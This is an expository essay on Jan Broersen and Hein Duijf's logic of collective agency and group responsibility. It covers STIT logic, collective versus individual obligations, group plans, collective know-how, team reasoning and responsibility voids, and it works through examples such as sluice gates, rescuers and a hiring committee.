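# Jan Broersen and Hein Duijf on collective agency and group responsibility

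## The question, the researchers and the logic of "seeing to it that"

Jan Broersen is a logician at Utrecht University, and Hein Duijf is a philosopher who took his doctorate there in 2018. Both work on responsibility for what several agents do together. In his thesis, *Let's Do It! Collective Responsibility, Joint Action, and Participation*, Duijf asks whether a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when no member is morally responsible for her involvement in it. He calls such a case a responsibility void. When a committee or other decision-making body makes the decision, Duijf and Van De Putte call this "the problem of no hands".

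In the book that followed, *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022), Duijf defines a void more broadly, as any morally bad outcome for which no involved agent is responsible. This definition doesn't require that a group be held responsible, so a harm involving an artificial intelligence system can qualify even if the people around the system never formed a group. Philosophers care about voids partly because many of them take voids to prove that collective responsibility is something over and above the responsibility of individuals. If voids are rare, or arise only under unusual conditions, that argument is much weaker.

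### The REINS project

The thesis came out of REINS (Responsible Intelligent Systems), a project Broersen led on a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council. Its long-term aim was software that checks who is responsible for what when people and machines act together. At the start, REINS (2014) divided the work into three questions: which logic can express responsibility in individual and joint action, how to reason about degrees of responsibility and risk under a body of norms such as a legal system, and how to automate the checking. The project began in Utrecht's computing department and later listed the philosophy department as its host.

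Duijf, a mathematician by training, joined in May 2014 to work on logics for collective responsibility, according to REINS's *Project members*. Allard Tamminga, a philosophical logician who also taught in Groningen, wrote with Duijf about group plans. Estelle Doriot studied grades of responsibility. Niels van Miltenburg had a background in the philosophy of free will, and Sander Beckers in the study of causation. Aldo Ramírez Abarca joined in 2016 and later wrote a thesis on logics of responsibility, which Broersen supervised and Duijf co-supervised.

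REINS's *Publications Hein Duijf* lists several articles on the themes of the thesis: the 2016 article with Tamminga, one from 2017 on participatory intentions, and two from 2018, one on voids and cooperation and the other, with Broersen and John-Jules Meyer, on conflicting intentions. In the thesis, Duijf looked for one account of moral responsibility. In his 2022 book he still combines logic and game theory, but he now uses a small set of models to represent several conceptions of moral responsibility and asks under what conditions voids cannot occur.

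### Moments, histories and choices

Most of this work is based on STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), which describes an action by what it guarantees. If Ann flips a switch and the light is bound to come on, her action is described the same way whether she uses her left hand or her elbow.

STIT represents time as a tree, a picture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* describes as naive and familiar to everyone. The points of the tree are moments. The tree branches only forwards, so each moment has a single past and an open future. A history is one complete path through the tree, or one full way the world could go.

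Many histories usually pass through a given moment. An agent's possible actions at that moment divide these histories into non-overlapping sets, one for each action. When she acts, she confines the world to one of these sets. She does not choose which history in the set comes about, since that depends on what everyone else does and perhaps on luck.

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* credits the usual truth condition for "seeing to it that" to the logician Brian Chellas. Under this condition, agent $i$ sees to it that $p$ at a moment $m$ on a history $h$ exactly when $p$ holds on every history compatible with the choice she is making.

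$$m/h \models [i\ \text{stit}]\,p \iff m/h' \models p \ \text{ for every } h' \in \text{Choice}_i^m(h)$$

Taken literally, this means Ann sees to it that two and two are four, since that holds on every history whatever she does. Logicians who find this unacceptable use a "deliberative" version, which adds that $p$ must not already be inevitable. The addition matters for blame. If someone throws a man off a building and the man kills a passer-by when he lands, he had no choice that would have avoided the death, so he did not see to it in the deliberative sense.

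For a group, the model takes what its members' choices leave open jointly. If Ann's choice confines the world to one set of histories and Bas's choice confines it to another, the pair's choice is the overlap:

$$\text{Choice}_G^m(h) = \bigcap_{i \in G} \text{Choice}_i^m(h)$$

The group sees to it that $p$ when $p$ holds throughout the overlap. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013) write in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* that a group's choices consist only of its members' choices. A group action is therefore a combination of individual actions, one for each member. The members need not share an intention or know that the others exist.

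The model also requires that, whatever each agent chooses, the overlap of their choices contains at least one history, so nobody can take away another agent's options by what she does at the same moment. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call this condition, independence of agents, the central axiom of the theory and read it as an expression of freedom of choice. It also limits how a situation can be described. If two people lunge for the last chair, "sitting down" cannot be an available choice for both, because they cannot both succeed. The model has to give each of them something like "trying to sit down".

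A small example has all of this in it. Ann and Bas each hold a key to a sluice gate above a farmer's field. The gate opens, and the field floods, only if both of them turn their keys. Each can turn the key or leave it, which gives four histories:

| | Bas turns his key | Bas leaves his key |
|---|---|---|
| Ann turns her key | $h_1$: the field floods | $h_2$: the field stays dry |
| Ann leaves her key | $h_3$: the field stays dry | $h_4$: the field stays dry |

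Suppose both turn their keys, so that the actual history is $h_1$. Ann's choice limits the possible histories to $\{h_1, h_2\}$. The field is dry on $h_2$, so Ann does not see to it that the field floods. Bas's choice limits them to $\{h_1, h_3\}$, and the field is dry on $h_3$, so he does not see to it either. Their choices together leave only $h_1$, on which the field is flooded, so as a pair they see to it that the field floods.

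The overlap here is a single history, but it can contain more than one. Grossi and colleagues give an example with two agents, one with three choices and the other with two. One of the six combinations leaves two outcomes open, so in that case even the two agents' choices together do not settle what happens.

If people were responsible only for what they guarantee alone, the flood would already be a responsibility void, though a trivial one. Hardly anyone would accept that Ann and Bas are both blameless. A fuller account requires a standard for what each of them ought to have done, which Duijf builds from a ranking of outcomes, and knowledge of what they were thinking.

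### Causing, knowing and intending

Duijf summarised the thesis for REINS's *Workshop on Collective Responsibility, Joint Action, and Participation* and named two ideas on which it rests. One is that what a person ought to do on her own may differ from what she ought to do as a member of a particular group. The other is that blame depends on whether a person simply causes an outcome, causes it knowingly, or brings it about intentionally. Classifying actions by these three modes and by who acts gives nine kinds of action.

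| Mode | One agent | The group | A member's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | causal action | collective causal action | causally contributory action |
| Knowing | knowingly doing | collectively knowingly doing | knowingly contributing |
| Intentional | intentionally doing | collectively intentionally doing | intentionally participating |

The last column covers cases like Ann's. She did not flood the field, but she contributed to the flood that she and Bas caused together.

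The three modes go back to Broersen's work before REINS. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) credits him with a division into causal, informational and motivational responsibility. The most developed piece of this work is *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009), published in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in 2011. *Mens rea* is the legal term for a guilty mind. Broersen took from American criminal law a list of five grades, from most to least culpable: acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently, and under strict liability, where the agent's state of mind is irrelevant. He set out to define all but the first, which needs a theory of goals. He took up the first in *Making a Start with the stit Logic Analysis of Intentional Action* (2011).

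His version of STIT differs from the standard one in that an action takes effect at the next moment instead of at once. He made this change partly because the standard logics for several agents are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid. He also added knowledge to the logic. An agent knowingly sees to it that $p$ if her action guarantees $p$ in every situation that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. His example is a train passenger who unknowingly carries a fatal disease and infects her neighbour by choosing the seat next to him. She sees to it that he falls ill, and she could have sat elsewhere, but she does not infect him knowingly, and Broersen denies that she has committed a guilty act.

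The logic expresses a duty as a conditional: if the agent fails in it, she brings about a violation. The grades of guilt differ in what counts as failing. Under the reckless grade, Ann fails in a duty to keep the field dry unless she knowingly guarantees that it stays dry. Under the knowing grade, she fails only if she knowingly guarantees that it floods. Broersen also found an intermediate grade, missing from the legal list, under which she fails if she knows that she is not guaranteeing a dry field.

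These definitions lead to different results in the sluice example. Assume that Ann and Bas both know how the gate works. By turning her key, Ann knowingly gives up her guarantee that the field stays dry, so she violates the reckless duty and the intermediate one. So does Bas. But neither violates the knowing duty, because neither guarantees the flood. An axiom of Broersen's logic also implies that an agent cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment, so Ann cannot even know, as she turns her key, that the field is about to flood. A legal system that punished only knowing wrongdoing would find both of them innocent, although the field flooded.

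Broersen's 2009 version has group operators for action but not for knowledge or obligation. He lists several candidates for group knowledge without choosing among them, so the version does not settle whether Ann and Bas together know that the field will flood. They do if group knowledge means whatever follows from pooling what the members know, since each has half of the information needed, but not if it means something that each member must know. Duijf addresses this gap with his account of collective know-how.

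### The trouble with larger groups

Under the overlap definition, adding a member to a group can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged. So whatever a group guarantees, every larger group containing it also guarantees. Broersen states this as an axiom. If Cleo, a colleague, is asleep at home while Ann and Bas turn their keys, then in STIT the group of Ann, Bas and Cleo sees to it that the field floods. So does the whole population of the town, provided Ann and Bas live there.

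Nicolas Troquard, who had earlier written with Broersen on what groups can do, objects that this does not match how people talk about group responsibility. According to Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, the principle holds in all but one of the STIT logics in *Facing the Future* (2001), the standard book on the subject by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. The exception has the opposite rule, that if a group brings something about, no larger group containing it does. This excludes Cleo, but it also means denying that three people carried a piano if two of them could have managed it, which is odd. Responsibility for what a gang does may lie with the gang, with part of it, or with several parts, and Troquard thinks that neither rule can distinguish these cases.

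His own proposal starts from a neighbouring logic, that of "bringing it about", and adds what he calls a cohesion network. This is a diagram of who helps whom inside a group. Its points are smaller groups or single members, and an arrow from one to another stands for successful assistance. Agent $i$ successfully assists $j$ in achieving $p$ when $j$ tries to achieve $p$ and $i$ brings it about that, if $j$ tries, $p$ results:

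$$[i:j]\,p \;=\; E_i(A_j\,p \to p) \wedge A_j\,p$$

Here $E$ stands for bringing about and $A$ for trying. A group brings about $p$ if it has at least one admissible network that includes every member and in which all the assistance takes place. For three people lifting a piano, Troquard uses a network in which each one helps the other two. The group lifts the piano if each of them tries to lift it and each brings it about that, if the other two try, the piano goes up. Cleo neither tries nor helps anyone, so she isn't part of the group that lifts the piano. The logic is decidable because every statement about a group reduces to statements about individuals. But someone has to decide which networks are admissible in each case, and Troquard concedes that his account of group trying, on which a group tries when each member does, is arguably too simple.

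The objection is strongest against Duijf's causal mode, in which a group's action is only a combination of its members' actions. It is weaker against any verdict on Cleo, because Duijf treats a member's contribution separately, and belonging to a group that guaranteed the flood does not by itself count as contributing to it.

Troquard's remedy also has a drawback when the topic is blame. Suppose Ann and Bas turned their keys only to see whether the locks had rusted. Neither was trying to flood anything, so no arrow in any network holds, and the pair did not bring about the flood in Troquard's logic, although they did in STIT.

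## What a group ought to do and what each member ought to do

Whether Ann and Bas are to blame for the flood depends on what each ought to have done individually and what they ought to have done as a pair. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf (2017) study such obligations for groups whose members agree on a plan. Tamminga and Frank Hindriks, a philosopher in Groningen, develop the same kind of model further in *The irreducibility of collective obligations* (2019), where they argue that a group's obligations are more than the obligations of its members taken one by one.

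### Optimal actions

This model replaces the branching tree of STIT logic with a table. It has finitely many agents, each with a finite list of actions, and an outcome consists of one action by each agent. A moral code assigns 1 to each outcome that is ideal and 0 to each that isn't.

Nobody chooses an outcome alone, so the model also needs a way to rank actions, which it takes from the philosopher John Horty. Let $d$ be the mark of an outcome, and let $a_G$ and $b_G$ be two actions open to a group $G$, which may have only one member. Then $a_G$ is at least as good as $b_G$ if it does at least as well whatever the outsiders do:

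$$a_G \succeq b_G \iff d(a_G, c) \geq d(b_G, c) \ \text{ for every combination } c \text{ of outsiders' actions}$$

If this holds and the reverse does not, $a_G$ dominates $b_G$. An action is optimal when no alternative dominates it. A person meets her individual obligation by performing one of her optimal actions, and a group meets its collective obligation by performing one of its optimal group actions. An agent or group ought to see to it that something holds when each of their optimal actions guarantees it.

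The two obligations can differ because who counts as an outsider differs. When Ann considers only her own choice, Bas is an outsider and she has to allow for anything he might do, but when the two consider what to do as a pair, his action is part of what they are choosing.

Tamminga and Hindriks illustrate this with a drowning man and two rescuers, Angela and Bob. The rescuers will save him if both swim out or if both take a motor dinghy, but not if one swims and the other takes the dinghy.

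| | Bob swims | Bob takes the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 0 |
| Angela takes the boat | 0 | 1 |

For Angela, swimming is better if Bob swims, and taking the boat is better if he takes the boat. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and she meets her individual obligation whichever she picks. The same goes for Bob. If she swims and he takes the boat, both have met their individual obligations, but the man drowns. The pair ought to see to it that the man lives, but neither has an individual obligation to see to it.

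In a second version either of them can save him alone, Angela by swimming and Bob with the boat.

| | Bob takes the boat | Bob stays ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 1 |
| Angela stays ashore | 1 | 0 |

Swimming now dominates staying ashore, so Angela has an individual obligation to swim. In one of the pair's three optimal actions, however, Bob takes the boat while Angela stays on the beach. If they do that, the pair meets its group obligation even though Angela violates her individual one.

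Tamminga and Hindriks prove that a group and a part of that group never have contradictory obligations, so if Angela ought to ensure something, she and Bob are never obliged to ensure the opposite. But two groups that merely share a member can have contradictory obligations. Suppose Angela and Bob can save the man by both swimming, while Bob and a third bystander, Charlotte, can save him by both taking the dinghy. Then Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought to take the dinghy rather than swim, and Bob cannot do both. The group of all three is not obliged to use one method rather than the other, since both work.

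### Plans, and how a plan of good actions can fail

If Angela and Bob can talk first, they can reason from the group's standpoint by working out which group actions are optimal and then agreeing on who does what. Philosophers call this we-reasoning and economists call it team reasoning. Duijf's participatory reasoning has the same two steps. Each member first asks "What should we do?" and then "Which of my actions best helps bring that about?"

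A group plan, in this setting, is a set of optimal group actions that the members agree to keep to. It gives each of them a member obligation to perform her part in one of those actions. The table gives no reason why an agreement is morally binding, but Tamminga and Hindriks assume that it is when the plan aims at a morally significant outcome that requires several contributions.

In the first rescue, "we both swim" is a good plan, but "we both swim or we both take the boat" is a bad one, although either option would save the man. It is bad because Angela could swim while Bob takes the boat, and each would still have performed a part of some action in the plan.

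What the bad plan lacks is interchangeability, a property that the mathematician John Nash described in 1951 and that Tamminga and Hindriks call closedness. A plan $P$ is interchangeable if swapping one member's part between two actions in the plan never leads outside it:

$$\text{if } a, b \in P \text{ and } i \in G, \text{ then } (a_i,\, b_{G-i}) \in P$$

Here $b_{G-i}$ is what everyone in the group except $i$ does in $b$. A plan with only one group action is always interchangeable.

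Suppose Ann and Bas now play a game in which each controls a separate gate above the farmer's field. A gate lets through two units of water when fully open, one when half open and none when shut. The crop needs two or three units. It withers with less, and the field floods with four.

| | Bas: full (2) | Bas: half (1) | Bas: shut (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: full (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann: half (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
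| Ann: shut (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before they have a plan, Ann compares rows. Half gives 1, 1, 0 and shut gives 1, 0, 0, so half dominates shut. Full gives 0, 1, 1, which is worse than half in the first column and better in the last, so neither dominates the other. Her optimal actions are therefore full and half, and by symmetry so are Bas's. If both open their gates fully, they meet their individual obligations but the field floods. If Ann keeps her gate shut and Bas opens his fully, the crop gets exactly enough, even though Ann's action is dominated.

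The pair has five optimal actions, the cells marked 1. Suppose they agree that one will open fully and the other halfway. Either way, three units arrive. But if nobody settles who does which, both may open fully, and then four units arrive even though neither has departed from the plan.

Suppose they agree instead that Bas opens fully while Ann either opens halfway or keeps her gate shut. This plan also contains two group actions, but only Ann's part varies, so combining one member's part from one action with the other member's part from the other still gives an action in the plan. Once they have adopted the plan publicly, each can count on the other to keep to it. Ann then needs to consider only the first column, where full gives 0 and half and shut both give 1. Opening fully, which was optimal for her before, would now ruin the crop, while keeping her gate shut, which was dominated, is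 now as good as opening halfway. Bas needs to consider only Ann's last two rows. Full gives him 1 in both, half gives 1 and 0, and shut gives 0 in both, so full dominates the rest. Each member's optimal actions are now exactly the ones that the plan allows.

The central theorem generalises the example. If a plan is interchangeable and contains only optimal group actions, and every member does her part, then the group performs an optimal action. The proof starts with any action in the plan and replaces each member's part, one at a time, with what she actually does. Each replacement is a part that the plan allows, so by interchangeability the resulting group action stays in the plan. After the last replacement, the result is the action the group actually performed, which is optimal because every action in the plan is optimal.

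Strictly, interchangeability is sufficient but not necessary. If all four combinations in a two-by-two game are ideal, a plan that lists two diagonally opposite ones cannot fail, even though it is not interchangeable.

### What the theorem implies about blame

The theorem implies that if a group has adopted a good plan and still fails in its collective obligation, at least one member broke the plan. That member can be asked for an explanation, but she isn't necessarily to blame. Tamminga and Hindriks treat an unmet obligation as necessary for blame but not sufficient, and a member who fell ill on the way to her gate has an excuse. If the plan was bad, the group may fail even though everyone kept to it, and any fault then lies in adopting the plan.

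The guarantee also covers only what the group does, not the outcome. If a third person upstream can open another gate, the field may flood even if Ann and Bas perform an optimal group action.

The result depends on three assumptions. All the obligations come from one moral code, because two codes need not agree. They all hold at the same moment, so the model does not cover a plan whose later steps depend on how the earlier ones went. At least one outcome has to be ideal, because if every cell contained a 0, no action would dominate any other, so every action would be optimal and no group could fail.

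The members also have to adopt the plan publicly, so that each knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. Private assurances are not enough, as Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) illustrate in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* with three friends and a party. A group chat could have produced a commitment of all three, but if each pair agrees separately to come, there are only three commitments between pairs. Their logic also distinguishes a friend who declines from one who never answers. That matters for the theorem, because someone who never answered has not adopted the plan and has no member obligation to break. Whether strangers on a beach ought to make a plan at all is a further question. Tamminga and Hindriks cite the philosopher Virginia Held's view that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide how to act.

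### The argument against reduction

Tamminga and Hindriks argue against reduction without appealing to responsibility voids. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A group is only a set of individuals, and a group action is only a combination of their actions. They grant this to the individualist from the start.
2. To reduce collective obligations to individual ones, each statement about what a group ought to do must be logically equivalent to a conjunction of statements about what individuals ought to do.
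3. Individual obligations do not provide such an equivalent, because neither kind of obligation implies the other.
4. Member obligations do not provide one either.
5. So collective obligations do not reduce to obligations of individuals.
6. Blame requires an unmet obligation, so collective responsibility does not reduce either.

The two rescue tables establish the claim about individual obligations. The claim about member obligations needs more defence, because the plan theorem resembles the link an individualist wants. It differs in holding only for good plans and only in one direction. Suppose Ann and Bas agree that she will open her gate fully and he will keep his shut, but then both open their gates halfway. The crop gets its two units, so the pair has met its collective obligation even though neither followed the plan.

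The individualist can answer that a member obligation is still an obligation of an individual person, which is all she ever claimed. Tamminga and Hindriks reply that nobody can work out their member obligation without starting from the group's obligation, which therefore comes first. That is plausible, but it shifts the argument from logical equivalence to the order of explanation. An individualist could accept it and still deny that anything other than Ann and Bas bears a duty. She might also say that member obligations simply are individual obligations. The reply to this is stronger, because in the rescue examples Angela can meet either obligation without meeting the other.

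The step from obligation to responsibility is the weakest. An unmet obligation is only one condition for blame, which also depends on knowledge, intention and excuses. A difference between collective and individual obligations therefore doesn't imply a difference between collective and individual blame. Duijf has to settle that separately in his analysis of responsibility voids.

### Individualists without collective obligations

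Some individualists reject the idea that the group itself ought to do anything. In an abstract for the University of Oslo's *Practical Philosophy Seminar*, Niels de Haan describes the difficulty that a group with no organisation is not a moral agent and so cannot have moral duties, even where it seems that the group ought to act. On such a view, only Angela and Bob have duties, and the task is to say which duties each has.

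An obvious proposal is that each member has a conditional duty. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, considers two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that they can lift only together. If each has a duty to lift provided the other lifts, each may wait for the other, and if neither lifts, neither has violated a duty. Robert Goodin and Stephanie Collins have proposed more elaborate conditions to avoid this result. On Collins's version, roughly, each must do what she reasonably can to convince the other that she will help if he will. Schwenkenbecher doesn't reject such accounts outright, but she thinks they leave out how people approach these situations. Most people would try to talk a reluctant hiker into helping instead of treating his reluctance as fixed. In her view, the hikers have a collective obligation when each has reason to start from what they can do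 together.

Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, argue further against individualism with a harder example. One child is in the first room of a burning building and two are in the second. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, can't communicate, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same room.

| Children saved | Benny: second room | Benny: first room |
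|---|---|---|
| Agnetha: second room | 2 | 0 |
| Agnetha: first room | 0 | 1 |

Both should run to the second room. But if Agnetha asks only what she should do, she should go wherever Benny goes, and he should likewise go wherever she goes. One proposed way out starts from even odds on what the other will do. Choosing the second room then saves one child on average and choosing the first saves half a child, so each should choose the second. But each can foresee that the other will reason this way, and so must put the odds that the other will choose the second room well above even. Blomberg and Petersson object that this conclusion contradicts the even odds the reasoning started from. They see Collins's own solution as related to this reasoning. They allow that it may describe how people come to trust each other, but doubt that it makes the choice rational.

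The example also shows a limitation of marking outcomes only 1 or 0. If saving two children is the only ideal outcome, the model can't express that saving one child is better than saving none. The second room then dominates the first for each neighbour separately, so the difficulty disappears.

### Obligations that nobody has to contribute to

Blomberg and Petersson agree with Tamminga and Hindriks that collective obligations cannot be reduced to members' obligations, but they separate the two more sharply. On their account, several people ought to do something together if it leads to the best available outcome, they are jointly able to do it, and each has the capacity to view the situation as "ours" and reason about what "we" ought to do. They need not exercise that capacity, and it does not follow from the collective obligation that each member has a duty to contribute.

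Suppose Agnetha and Benny are both weak-willed, and each knows the other will not go to the second room. It would be pointless for either to go there alone, so neither is obligated to go. Blomberg and Petersson still think the two ought to save the children and are jointly to blame if they don't. At most, each is obligated to do their part if the other does.

Hindriks and Collins have separately argued that one person's unwillingness can deprive the other of the ability to contribute, and so the pair of its ability to succeed. The pair would then have no collective obligation to violate. Blomberg and Petersson answer that unwillingness takes away an opportunity but leaves the ability intact. A pianist and a flautist who refuse to play together are still able to play a duet. This seems right for plain refusal, since otherwise two people could escape a shared duty by both being known to be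 unwilling.

The example conflicts with the plan model less than it seems to, because Tamminga and Hindriks derive member obligations from a plan that everyone has adopted and expects everyone to follow. Two neighbours who each expect the other to fail have no such plan. The example does undermine the looser claim that a collective obligation always comes with member obligations.

A deeper disagreement concerns conflicts between the two perspectives. Tamminga and Hindriks allow that reasons for meeting an individual obligation can outweigh reasons for meeting a member obligation, or the other way round. Blomberg and Petersson deny that there is a neutral standpoint from which to weigh them. In their example, Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone or save three others together, and each gets extra moral credit for saving a child personally. As an individual, Agnetha may save the one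 child she is sure of saving, but as one of the pair she ought to try to save the three with Benny. Blomberg and Petersson hold that there is no final answer to whether saving the one child is permissible.

Their view also means that a group can be to blame even if one of its members has done nothing wrong. If Agnetha runs to the second room and Benny does not, they have failed the children, although she did everything she could. In *Collective blameworthiness and the group's perspective*, a working paper, Blomberg and Petersson discuss the individualist's complaint that this is unfair because blame aimed at the pair also falls on Agnetha, and feeling guilty is a kind of punishment. Their earlier answer was that guilt can be fitting for her as a member of the pair without reflecting on her as a private person.

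## When a group fails and no member is to blame

Ignorance is a common excuse for failing to meet an obligation. In his 2022 book, Duijf accordingly holds that someone can be to blame only if she knew how to do what she ought to have done and decided not to do it. So whether a group can fail without a blameworthy member depends partly on what it takes for one person, or several, to know how to do something.

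### Knowing that one can and knowing how

Suppose a player has to pick the ace of spades from a full deck lying face down. She knows that picking the ace is among her available actions, since it is one of the cards. But she doesn't know which card it is, so she doesn't know how to pick it. In the logic, $K_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$, and $\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds on at least one history through the present moment. Let $p$ stand for her picking the ace.

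| | Formula | Deck face down | Deck face up |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can pick the ace | $\Diamond[i\ \text{stit}]\,p$ | true | true |
| She knows that she can | $K_i\Diamond[i\ \text{stit}]\,p$ | true | true |
| She knows how to | $K_i\Diamond K_i[i\ \text{stit}]\,p$ | false | true |

The last formula comes from a theorem of Duijf's. He defines an agent as knowing how to do $p$ if there is some action $q$ such that she knows that she can knowingly do $q$, and knows that in doing so she would knowingly do $p$. The logic cannot express "there is some action $q$", but this is unnecessary because the theorem shows that an agent knows how to do $p$ exactly when she knows that she can knowingly do $p$. If she knows this, then $p$ itself can serve as $q$. Conversely, if she knows that she can knowingly do $q$, and that this would amount to knowingly doing $p$, then she knows that she can knowingly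 do $p$.

Duijf uses the deck to correct Broersen's 2011 article on guilty minds. Broersen had proposed a formula to express that an agent has the same kinds of choice in all the situations she cannot tell apart:

$$\Diamond K_i[i\ \text{stit}]\,p \to K_i\Diamond[i\ \text{stit}]\,p$$

If she can do $p$ knowingly, then she knows that she can do $p$. Duijf objects that this doesn't capture the idea of a uniform strategy, a single way of acting that works in all those situations. The player with the face-down deck knows that she can do $p$, but she has no such strategy.

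The philosophers John Horty and Eric Pacuit argued in 2017 that STIT needs types of action to deal with cases like this. A type is a label such as "bet heads" that fits many particular actions. In their puzzle, one person puts a coin on the table and another bets on which side is up. In one version the bettor knows how the coin lies, and in the other she doesn't. She has the ability to win, in the sense that requires knowledge, only in the first version. But in both versions, "she knows that she can win" is true and "it is possible for her to win knowingly" is false. Horty and Pacuit concluded that she has the ability if there is a type of action that she knows would win.

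Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, trace the problem to how Horty and Pacuit represent ignorance. In those models an agent can tell moments apart, but not the histories that run through a single moment. Those histories differ in which action she performs, so she never knows what she is doing, even when she bets heads on a coin she knows is heads up. If the model lets her know her own action, the second formula gives the right answer in both versions. Duijf and colleagues prove that this works generally by converting Horty and Pacuit's models into ones where two situations look alike to an agent only if they did before and she performs the same type of action in both. "She knowingly does $p$" is true in the new model exactly where Horty and Pacuit's own operator is true in the old one.

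The theorem shows that the logic needs no separate vocabulary for action types, though a defender of action types could reply that the conversion still uses them to decide which situations look alike. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca take the same approach to obligation in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. They rank the actions an agent can knowingly perform, which gives an objective and a subjective "ought".

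An example that goes back to the philosopher Donald Regan shows why blame must depend on what a person ought to do given what she knows. Floodwater threatens a group of miners who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuer doesn't know which. If she blocks the right shaft, everyone survives. If she blocks the wrong one, everyone drowns, and if she blocks neither, some die. It would be best to block the right shaft, but she doesn't know which one that is. Duijf thinks that what she ought to do in her ignorance depends on the right attitude to risk. She may have to block neither shaft if she ought to be cautious, or gamble on one if she ought to take risks.

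### What a group knows how to do

Duijf holds that collective know-how requires a division of tasks under which the group reaches its goal exactly when every member does her part. Each member must also know how to do her part, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. The group can then succeed without further communication if each member knowingly does her part.

Ann and Bas satisfy these conditions for flooding the field, provided it is common knowledge how the sluice gate works. Each has to turn one of the gate's two keys, each knows how to, and nothing else produces the flood. Angela and Bob do not satisfy the conditions for saving the drowning man, because they must either both swim or both take the boat. Each knows how to do either, but no division of tasks covers both methods. Duijf connects this to interchangeability, the property that makes a group plan safe. If the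 successful group actions form an interchangeable set, the group succeeds whenever each member does something compatible with success. Angela and Bob's two ways of saving the man do not form such a set.

The definition seems too strict for goals that one member can secure alone. Ann can keep the field dry on her own by leaving her key alone. But three of the four combinations of actions keep it dry, and no assignment of parts picks out exactly those three, so Ann and Bas do not count as collectively knowing how to keep it dry. A weaker condition would probably work better for such goals.

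A result like the plan theorem holds for groups that do have collective know-how. If such a group fails, at least one member knew how to do her part but did not knowingly do it. Duijf leaves open whether her reasons for departing from it might excuse her.

Ann cannot tell from any of this that Bas is turning his key as she turns hers. Broersen's logic ruled out such knowledge. Duijf and colleagues are less sure that it should be ruled out, since people often seem to know something about what others are doing. Game theorists, for instance, commonly assume that players know their opponents will avoid ridiculous moves. If Ann could know what Bas was doing, she could knowingly take part in causing a flood, which is much worse than taking a risk with someone's field.

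### Reasoning as a member

Collective know-how covers what the members could do, but blame also depends on what they were trying to do. Duijf approaches this through team reasoning, in which each member does her part in whatever is best for the team. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory, Sugden partly with the philosopher Natalie Gold. On this theory, whether an action is cooperative depends on the reasoning that led to it, so two people who think only about their own choices are not cooperating, even if they do the same things as people who are.

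The theory has a gap, which shows up in the ambiguous Hi-Lo game. One player chooses between X, Y and low, and the other between high and low. With illustrative payoffs to the team, the game looks like this:

| | Second player: high | Second player: low |
|---|---|---|
| First player: X | 2 | 0 |
| First player: Y | 2 | 0 |
| First player: low | 0 | 1 |

The second player should choose high, and the first should choose X or Y. But team reasoning assumes that there is a single best combination, and here there are two. So neither player can use it to decide what to do, even though the second player would choose high in both. Such ties are common. For example, if a motion needs three votes out of five to pass, it rarely matters whose votes they are.

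Participatory reasoning fixes this by splitting the question into two steps. The players first find the whole set of best group actions, here X with high and Y with high. Each then asks which of her own actions gives the best chance of ending up in that set. The second player chooses high, since low would rule out both of the best combinations, and the first chooses X or Y.

Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, compares participatory intentions with two other approaches: team reasoning and "pro-group" intentions, which are roughly intentions to further the group's interests. He finds cases where pro-group intentions guarantee successful cooperation and team reasoning does not, although defenders of team reasoning had claimed that advantage for it. He proves that if members have participatory intentions, they perform a best group action whenever either of the other approaches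 would guarantee one. He also shows that team reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain kind of intention held by people who think as individuals but have suitable preferences. This is a concession to the individualist about what people do, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of people are equally to blame when things go wrong.

For harm that a group causes intentionally, Duijf's thesis relies on the Complicity Principle, an idea associated with the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Under this principle, a person who intentionally participates in a collective wrong shares the blame for it, whether or not she made a difference. Suppose Cleo has a key too, any two keys open the gate, and all three colleagues turn theirs to ruin the farmer. The field would still have flooded if any one of them had held back, so none of them individually made a difference. All three are to blame under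 the principle, so there is no responsibility void.

The result depends on the principle, which anyone who thinks that blame requires making a difference will reject. But rejecting it has a serious drawback, because the three could then escape blame by having recruited one more person than they needed.

### Where a void can arise

That leaves bad outcomes that nobody intended. In 2018 Duijf proposed assigning blame for these by examining how each person reasoned towards her decision. His example is a hiring committee of three, Marie, Malcolm and Myra, who vote for Alice, Bill and Charlie respectively. Marie, as chair, breaks the tie in favour of Alice, who turns out to be a bad choice. Malcolm could have prevented this by voting for Charlie. He may not have cared whether Alice won, he may have expected Myra to vote for Bill, or it may not have occurred to him that he could vote for Charlie.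 In each case he is to blame only if that attitude, expectation or oversight was unreasonable.

Duijf uses this test to argue, first, that voids do not occur in competitive situations, meaning those where at least some of the people involved reason individually. If those people were justified in doing so, they reasonably took themselves to be in competition. Competition undermines a group's cohesion and its capacity to act as an agent, and on most theories a group that is not an agent cannot be responsible. The group therefore bears no blame, even if the outcome is tragic. If they were not justified, the group may well be to blame for failing to act together, but those who reasoned individually caused that failure, so the blame falls on them.

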